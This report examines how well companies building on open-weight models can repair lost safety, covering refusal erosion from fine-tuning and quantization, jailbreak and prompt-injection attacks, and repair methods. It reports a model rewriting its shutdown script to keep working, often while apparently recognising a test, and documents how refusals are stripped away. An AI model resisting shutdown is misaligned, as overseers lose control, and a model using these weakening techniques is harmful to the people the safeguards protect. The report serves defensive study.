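# Which safety properties downstream integrators can realistically repair in open-weight models

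## What does an integrator receive, and which protections stay behind?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse some requests. A company that uses an open-weight model can keep the weights on its own machines and change them as it likes, whereas with a closed model it sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) writes that open-weight models attract organisations through lower cost, data privacy and greater control, but that many adopt them without addressing the risks.

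A developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who downloads the model gets the result of that training. They don't get the filters and abuse monitoring that the developer runs around its own service. Firms that build products on downloaded models therefore start with less protection than the developer's own customers have. They can make up some of the difference by training the model further, editing its weights, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or limiting what it may do, but there are other faults they cannot fix.

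### The file and the firms that handle it

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its file is 60.8 GiB and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory; the smaller model runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. An integrator can therefore download for free the product of a training run that few companies could pay for. It usually doesn't get the training data or the training code, so it has little means of finding out why the model behaves as it does.

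Several organisations may stand between that training run and the user. The developer trains the original model and releases it. A hub distributes the files, and Hugging Face is the best known. A host runs open-weight models on its own hardware for paying customers. The integrator builds the model, tuned or not, into a product such as a bank's customer-service assistant. NVIDIA is one host of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the flagship that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in August 2026, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* page carries the notice that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". The roles can overlap. An integrator that runs the model on its own servers is also the host, so no one else can put a filter in front of the model.

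Developers often release both a pre-trained version of a model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruct version, which has been trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The two are easy to mix up on Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* page on Hugging Face, where the ready-made commands at the top fetch the pre-trained version and the longer code examples further down fetch the instruct version, whose name ends in "-it". An integrator who copies the wrong line gets a model without the instruct version's safety training.

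Many integrators then fine-tune the released model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A law firm might use a few thousand questions with answers in its house style. The training software compares the model's output with the wanted answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Adjusting all the weights takes a great deal of memory, so a common shortcut is an adapter, a small file of weight changes that can be attached to the model or removed. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For example, if W is a square matrix with 2,880 numbers on each side, matching the internal width of the gpt-oss models, it has about 8.3 million entries. If B has 16 columns and A has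 16 rows, together they have 92,160 entries, or roughly 1% as many.

Hubs also carry derivatives, which are models made by tuning or editing a released one. An integrator may therefore start with a model that is already several steps away from anything the developer tested.

### Two rates

The harmful-compliance rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model carries out. Testers send the model a fixed list of requests, and a grader, often another language model, judges whether it complied with each one. Papers often call this percentage the attack success rate, especially when the requests use a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past refusals.

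The measured rate of unsafe answers depends heavily on which requests are tested. On its older set of forbidden requests, OpenAI found no unsafe answers from gpt-oss-120b in the category of non-violent illicit advice. On a newer set with longer and less straightforward conversations, 69.2% of the model's answers in that category were acceptable. OpenAI had built the newer set to be hard, and its closed model o4-mini did slightly worse on it, at 65.8%. The gpt-oss-120b weights were the same in both tests, so an integrator who had seen only the first result would have thought there was nothing to fix in that category.

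Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. Harmful compliance and over-refusal rates should be considered together because a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero.

### Where safety sits

Safety protections can be built into the weights, the serving layer around them, or the product. The easiest way to see all three is to follow one message to, say, a travel company's assistant.

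The message first reaches the serving layer, the software that runs the model and passes text to and from it. A filter there may block the message. The filter is often a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and its accuracy limits how much protection it can add. If the message gets through, the refusal training in the model's weights may lead it to decline. A second filter can then check the model's answer before the user sees it. The serving layer also keeps logs, so staff can notice and close an account that has sent fifty versions of the same dangerous question.

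The product's design determines what effects a model's answers can have. For example, an assistant may be allowed to search for flights but not to buy a ticket until a person presses a button. Such limits matter most when the model reads material from strangers. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document, web page or tool result, and the model obeys them as if they came from its user. A model without access to the payment system cannot spend the customer's money, even if it obeys the hidden instructions.

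Filtering hazardous material out of the training data can also make the weights safer. OpenAI removed some of this material, above all on biosecurity, from the gpt-oss training data, and then trained the models to refuse as well. Filtering is a sturdier protection than refusal training because a model can't reveal what it never learned.

Only the protections in the weights arrive with the download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that whoever runs a closed model can add content filters and controls all access to it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up both. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but a downloader can leave it out, and the institute calls such safeguards trivial to disable. The institute says they can still prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated misusers, and give downstream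 developers something to build into their products. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents one such component, a guard model for developers whose subject matter is too nuanced for smaller classifiers or who have too few examples to train their own.

### What developers tell integrators

OpenAI warns in the gpt-oss card that some firms building on the models will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's products. It called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. It also says that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access once the weights are released.

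The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on that reasoning so that integrators could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. As a result, the reasoning may contain invented content or language outside OpenAI's safety policies. In the model card, OpenAI therefore tells integrators not to show it to users without filtering, moderating or summarising it first. An integrator who shows users the raw reasoning bypasses part of the safety training.

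The easiest fix an integrator can try is probably to write a rule into the system message, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation. The card also covers OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow such instructions when a user tries to override them.

| What the model should do | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (closed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the text of the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
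| Not say "access granted" when the system message forbids it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Withhold a phrase that the integrator's own instructions forbid | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Give no unsafe answer to known jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |

The open models are about level with the closed one on the last row and mostly trail it on the others. The smaller open model, which is the easiest for a small firm to run, broke the rule in about a third of the tests in the two middle rows. OpenAI says that a developer using gpt-oss may be less able to prevent jailbreaks through the system message than OpenAI is with o4-mini. It adds that integrators can fine-tune the models against the jailbreaks they encounter, which is a reasonable suggestion, but it doesn't report measurements of how well this works.

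Developers' statements on 2026 releases vary in how much useful information they give integrators. Google DeepMind reports that it did all its safety testing of Gemma 4 without filters, which matches what a downloader gets. But it reports only "minimal policy violations" and few unjustified refusals, without rates, so an integrator has no baseline for checking whether its own tuning has made either worse. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), on the company's Inkling models, stresses that release is irreversible and that a developer must consider the ecosystem a model enters as well as the model. DeepSeek has gone further in one respect, with a framework that sets conditions for opening the weights of future models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

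These are large developers with staff for the purpose. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examining the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. Almost all (99.6%) had a model card, the document that describes a model to those who download it, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. The larger problem for an integrator is that many safety sections consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model may generate harmful content, and omit how the model was tested, which failures were found, and what kinds of attack defeat its safety training. The cards also don't reliably disclose whether a model was trained on another model's outputs, in which case the way it refuses requests may come from a system the integrator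 has never heard of. Chae and colleagues found practically no relation between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation.

### How much stays behind: the DeepSeek measurement

Few published tests compare the same open-weight model with and without the developer's protections. Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, did this in November 2026 for its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), testing the model guarded, meaning with filters running around it, and unguarded. The tests covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations in the 84-page report: 16 of dangerous capabilities, 13 of the model's behaviour and tendencies, and 7 of its resistance to attack.

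The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last. They lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

Concordia's summary does not pair each gain with its fall, so one range cannot simply be subtracted from the other. The ranges do allow a rough lower bound on the loss that remained in one area. If the falls describe the unguarded model, which is the natural reading, the area where guardrails restored only 18.2 points had lost at least 40. Its guarded score under attack was therefore about 22 points or more below the unguarded model's score before any attack. On that reading, the recovery in biology could have been complete or as much as 18 points short. The guardrails made a large difference but still left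 a large loss in at least one area.

The model also misbehaved without a malicious user. The testers placed it in a working environment with a script that would switch it off when its task was done. It rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases in the unguarded condition and 12% in the guarded condition. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. An integrator might find 12% no more acceptable than 40%, but there is a simpler remedy for this particular fault in the product: keeping the shutdown script where the model cannot write to it.

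DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, which is a reason for caution with these figures. Concordia says that it agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no power to review, revise or veto the findings, and the results are unflattering enough to make that believable. The shutdown figures are less reliable. Concordia reports that the model frequently recognised this benchmark as a test, and Faisal reports signs of such awareness in 80% of unguarded shutdown runs. It is hard to say which way this shifts the result, because a model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or might treat the scene as a puzzle in which disabling the script is the expected move. The public summary also omits the number of cases, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between 40% and 12% might be due to chance.

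The testers sent prompts through an API and read the answers; they did not retrain the model. Their results therefore describe what an attacker can do by prompting it, and an attacker with the weights can do more. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) cites an earlier stress test by the American research group FAR.AI, which called the safeguards built into V4 Pro's weights brittle across high-risk areas.

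The most important caveat for integrators is that, according to Faisal, DeepSeek built the guardrails itself. DeepSeek knows how it trained the model and can see where its users attack it, while a typical integrator has neither advantage. The gain of 18.2 to 47.3 points shows what filters can add to this model when a capable developer builds them. I would not use it to predict what a firm would gain from an off-the-shelf classifier. But a narrow product might do better than DeepSeek did, because it can block more. A bank's assistant can refuse every question unrelated to banking, whereas DeepSeek's filters have to allow nearly everything that a general-purpose service might legitimately do. Concordia's summary also doesn't include an over-refusal rate for the guarded model, so we can't tell how many harmless requests the guardrails blocked.

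### What counts as a repair, and against whom

Because that number is missing, this report uses "repair" only for a measured gain on unseen prompts, reported with any increase in over-refusal or loss of capability.

The test prompts have to be unseen because a model can memorise the ones it was trained on. If an integrator fine-tunes on 500 jailbreaks and then tests on the same 500, a good score may only show that the model has memorised those prompts. Newly worded prompts of the same kind are a better test, and kinds of attack not used in the repair are better still.

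A repair's side effects can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a repair cuts harmful compliance from 30% to 5% but raises over-refusal from 4% to 25%. The repair prevents 25 harmful answers a day and turns away about 21,000 more harmless requests. That trade might be worth making for a product that handles questions about poisons, but it plainly isn't for a recipe site, where somebody would soon switch the repair off. Capability needs to be measured too, because a model too degraded to give dangerous instructions is probably also too degraded to do its job.

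Whether a repair holds depends on who is pushing against it, and there are three people to keep in mind.

One is the ordinary user, who means no harm but may ask for something dangerous out of ignorance or distress, or get a bad answer to an innocent question. Because this user does not keep rephrasing a request, a moderate improvement in the weights or a simple filter can be enough.

Another is the user who keeps trying to get a forbidden answer from the product. Concordia's adaptive attacks are a reasonable proxy for such a user. The user can reach the model only through the integrator's interface, so every attempt passes through the filters and leaves a record, and the integrator can close the account. Someone who plants a prompt injection on a web page has no account to close, but belongs in the same category because that attack also has to work through the product.

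The last is someone with their own copy of the weights, who runs the model with no filter and nobody reading the logs. The only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, and this person can train them away. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training needed to undo it. For current methods, the UK AI Security Institute puts this at dozens of examples and a matter of minutes. Even if an integrator built a far more resistant version, this person could still use the original, which remains on the hub.

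## What does further tuning do to a model's safety, and can the loss be avoided?

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests even when none of the tuning examples is harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo both gave more harmful responses after being tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Tuning on openly harmful examples did more damage, but a firm can screen those out.

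*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins et al., 2025) reviews the work that followed. Lyu et al. weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat by tuning it on school maths problems. He et al. searched for the harmless examples that did the most damage to safety and found that these tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss in models that process sound.

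The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave the pre-trained Llama-2-7B their own safety training, then tuned it on three harmless tasks. It then carried out 66.0% of harmful test requests when the task was school maths, 46.4% when it was writing Python code, and 6.2% when it was classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. Their safety training used only 10,000 examples, far fewer than a large developer would use, so a released instruct model might lose less.

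### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. An answer that opens with "I can't help" therefore nearly always goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to comply. *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens.

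This makes refusals easy to undo. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability of a compliant opening times the probability of continuing from it. If safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 1% but leaves the chance of continuing at 90%, the model gives a harmful answer 0.9% of the time. Tuning on thousands of examples that all begin the task immediately might raise the chance of a compliant opening to 50%. The rate of harmful answers would then be 45%, even with the chance of continuing unchanged. The film-review task may have done so little damage because its answers are single labels, so training on them hardly affects how the model opens a longer reply.

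Researchers can test this account by writing the start of a reply themselves and letting the model continue. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruct model. The model almost never complied when it started its own replies, but when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, an automated judge found harmful content in 18.0% of the answers.

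Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged safety training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly, in total across the answer, as standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. The difference persisted between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded. An integrator benefits only if the developer has used this method or if the integrator has the resources to repeat the safety training.

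The loss of safety may also depend on how closely the integrator's data resembles the developer's safety data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) cites research by Hsiung and colleagues, who found that guardrails weaken when the two datasets have similar internal representations, the patterns of numbers that the model computes as it reads a text. A plausible explanation is that safety training teaches the model to refuse when certain patterns appear, and that harmless examples with the same patterns but direct answers weaken this association. A pharmacy's questions about drug doses, for instance, might resemble the questions about poisons that the developer trained the model to refuse. Integrators can rarely check for this because they rarely have the developer's safety data.

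A related explanation is that the model's internal representations drift. An instruct model can refuse selectively because harmful and harmless requests produce different internal patterns, and *Q-realign* (2026) found that fine-tuning blurs the difference. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned one copy of a model on harmful examples and trained another to prefer safe answers. The changes in the two copies' weights gave them a "danger direction" and a "safety direction". They then tuned the original model on harmless data and tracked step by step how far its weights moved along each direction. This distance is the inner product ⟨θₜ − θ₀, V⟩, where θ₀ is the starting weights, θₜ is the weights after t steps and V is the direction scaled to length one.

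Tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved its weights steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score, on a scale where higher is safer, fell from about 5 to below 1. The score dropped only from 5 to 4 while the weights covered most of the distance, then collapsed after the drift had slowed. An integrator who tested an early checkpoint and then kept tuning could easily miss the damage. The same drift appeared in three models and two datasets, and more data made it worse. The final score was 3.8 after tuning on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000. Pushing the weights artificially along the danger direction also lowered safety, which is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation alone.

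To test whether the damage comes from the new answers or from the tuning process itself, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but tuned Llama-3.2-1B on answers it had written itself. Harmful answers increased far less than after tuning on the datasets' original answers, so most of the damage seems to come from material that differs from what the model would have written. But the paper describes its starting models as instruction-tuned, while its links lead to the pre-trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. If the team tuned those versions, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the increase came from learning to follow instructions.

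### What public derivatives have lost

Han and Takahashi tested 14 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) already published on Hugging Face, using 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in all. Two of the checkpoints, the instruct models Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, were the baselines for the other twelve. Each checkpoint received four scores out of 100, where higher is better. The table gives the difference from the instruct model in points, so a negative number is a loss.

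| Model | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B group, mean of 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pre-trained version | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B group, mean of 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

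Aegis-SFT-DPO's model card mentions content safety, and its maker tuned the model on an NVIDIA content-safety dataset, but it scored about 42 on resisting harmful requests, compared with 55.8 for the instruct model. Vikhr-Instruct scored about 62, even though its card has no safety note and its maker was training it to reason step by step. A firm choosing between them by their model cards would probably have picked the less safe one.

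The maker of Aegis-SFT-DPO probably started from the pre-trained Llama model, which never had the instruct model's safety training, so tuning may not be what made Aegis-SFT-DPO unsafe. Its losses are close to the pre-trained model's, and the audit found that at one layer both models' weights lie 18.3% from the instruct model's, compared with 0.9% to 3.8% for five other Llama derivatives. A coding model in the group also lies 18.3% away. Without Aegis-SFT-DPO, the coding model and the pre-trained model, the average safety loss in the Llama group shrinks from 4.9 points to 0.9, while general ability still falls by 7.6. On this reading, much of the apparent safety loss comes from starting with the wrong model, which an integrator can easily avoid.

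Safety in the Qwen group barely changed overall, but individual models changed substantially in both directions. Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5 points on resisting harmful requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, trained to call software tools, gained 18.5 points on that measure but lost 29.7 on accepting harmless requests. All four Qwen derivatives refused more harmless requests than the instruct model. The instruct model accepted an average of 46.4% of these requests, many of them chosen because they sound alarming, while the derivatives accepted 26.3%. These refusals were the group's biggest fault, and a firm that checked only for harmful answers would have missed them.

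Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-27B. On average, resistance to harmful requests rose by 1.4 points in the 8B group and fell by 2.3 in the 27B group. General ability fell by an average of 13.4 and 8.5 points respectively, and was the only one of the four scores whose average fell in every group.

These averages don't show how much safety a typical derivative loses, though the audit is better evidence that derivatives vary widely. The sample is small, most of its models are tiny by current standards, and the team picked models with good documentation. It also includes models that someone weakened on purpose, such as one tuned on harmful examples. A Llama derivative whose maker had removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points on resisting harmful requests, which suggests that this score is not very sensitive. This may be partly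 because every model ran under a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests. The labels are also noisy, since all three AI judges agreed on only 22.4% of the answers they checked.

Inspecting a model's internals could miss a safety loss that testing revealed. The team compared each derivative's refusal direction, the internal direction that separates harmful from harmless requests, with the instruct model's. Sushi-Coder's direction was almost unchanged, with a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, despite the model's large safety loss.

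### How far a safety score moves by chance

An integrator has to compare safety scores from before and after its own tuning to know whether the tuning did harm, but Fraser and colleagues found that such scores are unstable. They produced 150 fine-tuned checkpoints from two models and gave each one the same 440 unsafe requests. For each set-up, they used five random seeds, which fix arbitrary details of training such as the order of the examples, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

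In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B fulfilled 73% of the requests after four passes through Dolly with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests, even though the data and settings were identical. Scores also varied across repeated tests of the same model, more so for tuned models than for the originals.

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. The Llama models gave more harmful answers on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Even for Llama, the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a team with only one tuned model might have concluded the opposite.

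A firm that tunes once, applies a fix, tunes again and sees a five-point improvement therefore has little evidence that the fix worked. It should use several seeds, or at least repeat the test several times, with the same prompts and temperature before and after the fix. It should also read some of the answers. On one hate-speech prompt, the evaluator marked both a tuned Llama model and a tuned Mistral model as complying, but the Llama text was essentially harmless and the Mistral text was highly toxic.

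### Compression for cheaper serving

Many integrators compress a model before serving it, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy limits each weight to one of sixteen values and is about a quarter of the original's size. Integrators often test whether the smaller copy still performs its task but assume it is still safe.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests, using 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the quality score improved or fell by no more than two points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B in GPTQ, a common 4-bit format, where refusals fell by 68.2 points and the quality score rose by 8.5. Seven of the nine were among the eleven combinations that used GPTQ or a similar format,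 AWQ. GGUF, the format many people use to run models on their own machines, did much better, never changing the judged refusal rate by more than 2.8 points at five bits or more.

Compression can also make a model more cautious. Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small instruct models with their originals. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B became more harmful, with harmful continuations rising from 18.0% to 24.2% when Kaya forced its replies to begin compliantly. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

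To find out why, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors, so that the weights changed by the same amount in a different pattern. The effect averaged close to zero over several shuffles. Scaling the original errors up or down changed the model's behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore depends on which weights are rounded up or down, and the number of bits predicts it poorly. One popular 4-bit GGUF version, Q4_K_M, shifted neither the Qwen2.5 nor the Llama model. Kadadekar likewise found only small changes in refusals with Q4_K_M, although one of six models still failed the wider safety checks.

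Integrators can address this by running the same safety prompts through the original model and the exact file they will deploy, then comparing the overall rates. Individual answers are a bad guide, because in Kaya's tests the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, whose overall rates barely moved.

### Adding safety examples to the tuning data

Firms that do their own tuning can try to prevent the loss. The simplest method, which Bianchi and colleagues proposed in 2023, is to mix safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data and otherwise train as usual. According to Alssum and colleagues, the earlier work showed that safety examples amounting to up to 5% of the task data are enough, and that larger shares can make the model refuse too much.

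Alssum and colleagues tested the method on task data in which 10% of the examples were harmful question-and-answer pairs. After plain tuning on the school-maths task, the model carried out 76.7% of harmful requests. Mixing in safety examples, which needs no new software, cut this to 5.8%, while the share of maths problems solved fell only from 22.4% to 21.4%.

A more elaborate approach is to replay the original model's behaviour during tuning. Before training starts, the integrator runs a set of safety prompts through the original model and saves its logits, the raw scores that it gives to every possible next token. During training, a penalty applies whenever the tuned model's logits on those prompts move away from the saved ones:

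total loss = task loss + λ × (distance between new and saved logits)²

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Alssum and colleagues compared several such methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a model new tasks without losing old ones. This one, Dark Experience Replay (DER), did best overall. On clean maths data, it cut harmful compliance from 66.0% to 0.5%, while the maths score fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. When harmful examples made up 30% of the data, harmful compliance was 4.8%. With 10% harmful examples, using 50 safety examples instead of 250 raised it only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

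The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on the maths task. The last two columns come from the runs with 10% harmful data, and a dash means they gave no figure.

| Method | What the integrator needs | Harmful compliance, clean data | Harmful compliance, 10% harmful data | Maths problems solved | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain tuning | Task data only | 66.0% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
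| Mixing in safety examples | About 250 safety examples | – | 5.8% | 21.4% | – |
| Lisa | About 250 safety examples and changed training code | 0% | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| DER | About 250 safety examples, saved logits and changed training code | 0.5% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |
| LwF | The original model and changed training code | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |

DER's weakness, shown in the last column, is that the tuned model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 1.3% after plain tuning. Such requests are rare in most products, but a medical or security product might turn away many legitimate customers.

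An integrator may also find it hard to match these results. The team replayed safety examples from the same collection it had used for the model's safety training, whereas an integrator would have to use a public collection that may differ from the developer's. The integrator does have the original weights, so it can at least record how the original model answers any prompts it chooses. The test requests were also plain harmful questions without jailbreaks, so a low rate of harmful answers is encouraging for ordinary use but is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user.

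### Limiting how far the model can move

Other methods restrict what tuning can change. They suit a firm that has no safety examples, and their results vary a great deal.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates which weights matter most for safety and penalises changes to them. The estimate requires some safety data before training starts. In tests by Alssum and colleagues, harmful compliance was still 44.8% after clean maths tuning with EWC, and EWC reduced the score on the coding task from 20.7% to 8.5%.

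Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the tuned model's internal state close to the original's while both process the integrator's own task data. It appears to strike the best balance in the table, with little harmful compliance and little over-refusal. But harmful compliance rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the data, and on Mistral-7B the method cut the maths score from 49.8% to 36.6%. In the paper's main results, its harmful compliance rates are also identical to the decimal for clean and poisoned data on all three tasks. This may be a copying error, so an integrator should repeat the test before relying on LwF.

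Several methods act on adapters or on particular tokens. One of them, SaLoRA, is a version of the LoRA adapter that steers weight changes away from the parts of the model most involved in safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on a 3B Llama instruct model that refused 82% of harmful requests before tuning. After tuning on harmless data, the model refused 95% with ordinary LoRA and 99% with SaLoRA. Harmless tuning evidently doesn't always weaken refusals, so this test had no safety loss for SaLoRA to prevent. When 5% of the tuning data was openly harmful, the model tuned with SaLoRA still complied with 84% of harmful requests, so the method did not protect it from bad data.

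Qi, Panda and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training objective that limits changes to the first tokens of an answer. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a similar idea to safety-related tokens in a method called PACT. With 10% harmful data, PACT held harmful compliance on one benchmark to 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B and had the highest task accuracy of the methods compared. Either method would require an integrator to modify its training code, which is a modest job for a machine-learning engineer but a real obstacle for a firm that tunes models through a web form.

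### Changing the prompt template

A prompt template is the fixed text that surrounds each user message, including any system message. Lyu and colleagues, who had found that tuning on school maths made models less safe, proposed leaving the safety instruction out of the template during tuning and adding it when the model is deployed. This is meant to let the model learn its new task without also learning to ignore the safety instruction.

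Running a model with a safety instruction needs no extra data and almost no work, so it is worth trying alongside other methods. It probably isn't enough by itself. Han and Takahashi used a safety instruction with every model in their audit, and some derivatives still scored far below the instruct model. They didn't also test the models without it, so we can't tell from the audit how much it helped.

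### Screening out the examples that do damage

If some harmless examples do more damage than others, an integrator can try to remove the more damaging ones. An ordinary toxicity filter won't find them, because their text is harmless. Wang and colleagues score each example by the change it would cause in the model's weights. They compute the update from a single training step on the example, scale it to a standard length, and measure how far it points along the danger and safety directions. The risk score is the danger figure minus the safety figure. Without scaling, short answers would get inflated scores.

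They then tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples with different levels of risk. The copy tuned on the riskiest group carried out 71.3% of harmful requests, compared with 2.6% for the copy tuned on the safest group. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79.8% and 4.7%. Harmful compliance fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest in ten of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and danger direction.

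The scores can also carry over to larger models. When the team used scores from Qwen3-8B to choose data for Qwen3-32B, the larger model's harmful compliance was 28.9% after tuning on the riskiest group and 2.0% after tuning on the safest. An integrator could therefore score its data on a small model before paying to tune a larger one. It would still need collections of harmful and safe answers, two preparatory training runs to build the directions, and someone who can work with gradients.

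The team also tried a simpler method, ranking examples with an existing reward model that rates how safe an answer looks. It separated the riskiest and safest groups nearly as well, with an average gap of 43.8 percentage points against 49.9 for the team's own method. It ordered the middle groups badly, but this may not matter to a firm that only wants to discard its worst examples. *DataShield* (2026) offers another filter for the same purpose.

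Screening is of limited use when the product needs the risky examples. He et al. found that mathematical formatting was common among damaging examples, and a maths tutor can't be trained without it. In that case, adding safety examples is more promising than removing task data. All these methods require control over the training run. A firm that downloads a model that someone else has already tuned can't prevent the damage from that tuning, and usually doesn't have the original tuning data.

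## Can refusals be restored once they are lost?

A firm that downloads a derivative model whose refusals have been weakened can often make it refuse harmful requests again, without the original tuning data and sometimes without any training. Published repairs do well on test sets of plainly worded harmful requests but less well against determined attackers, and several also make the model refuse harmless requests. It is much less clear whether a repair survives further tuning.

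The repairs differ mainly in what the integrator must have.

| Repair | What the integrator needs | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | Safety data and a training run | Weights |
| One-example patch | One safety example and a very short training run | Weights |
| Safety vector | The original instruct model and an unsafe copy of it, or a ready-made vector | Weights |
| Run-time steering | A direction taken from the original model, and serving software that can alter activations | Activations, during each answer |
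| Weight editing | The original instruct model and some harmful and harmless prompts | Weights |
| Repair during compression | The original instruct model, some prompts and control of the compression | Compressed weights |

### Retraining on safety data

The most direct repair is for the integrator to repeat some of the safety training on the derivative, using either harmful requests paired with refusals or pairs of better and worse answers. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on answer pairs as the usual remedy, but notes that it takes a lot of computing and needs examples from the product's own field, which firms often lack.

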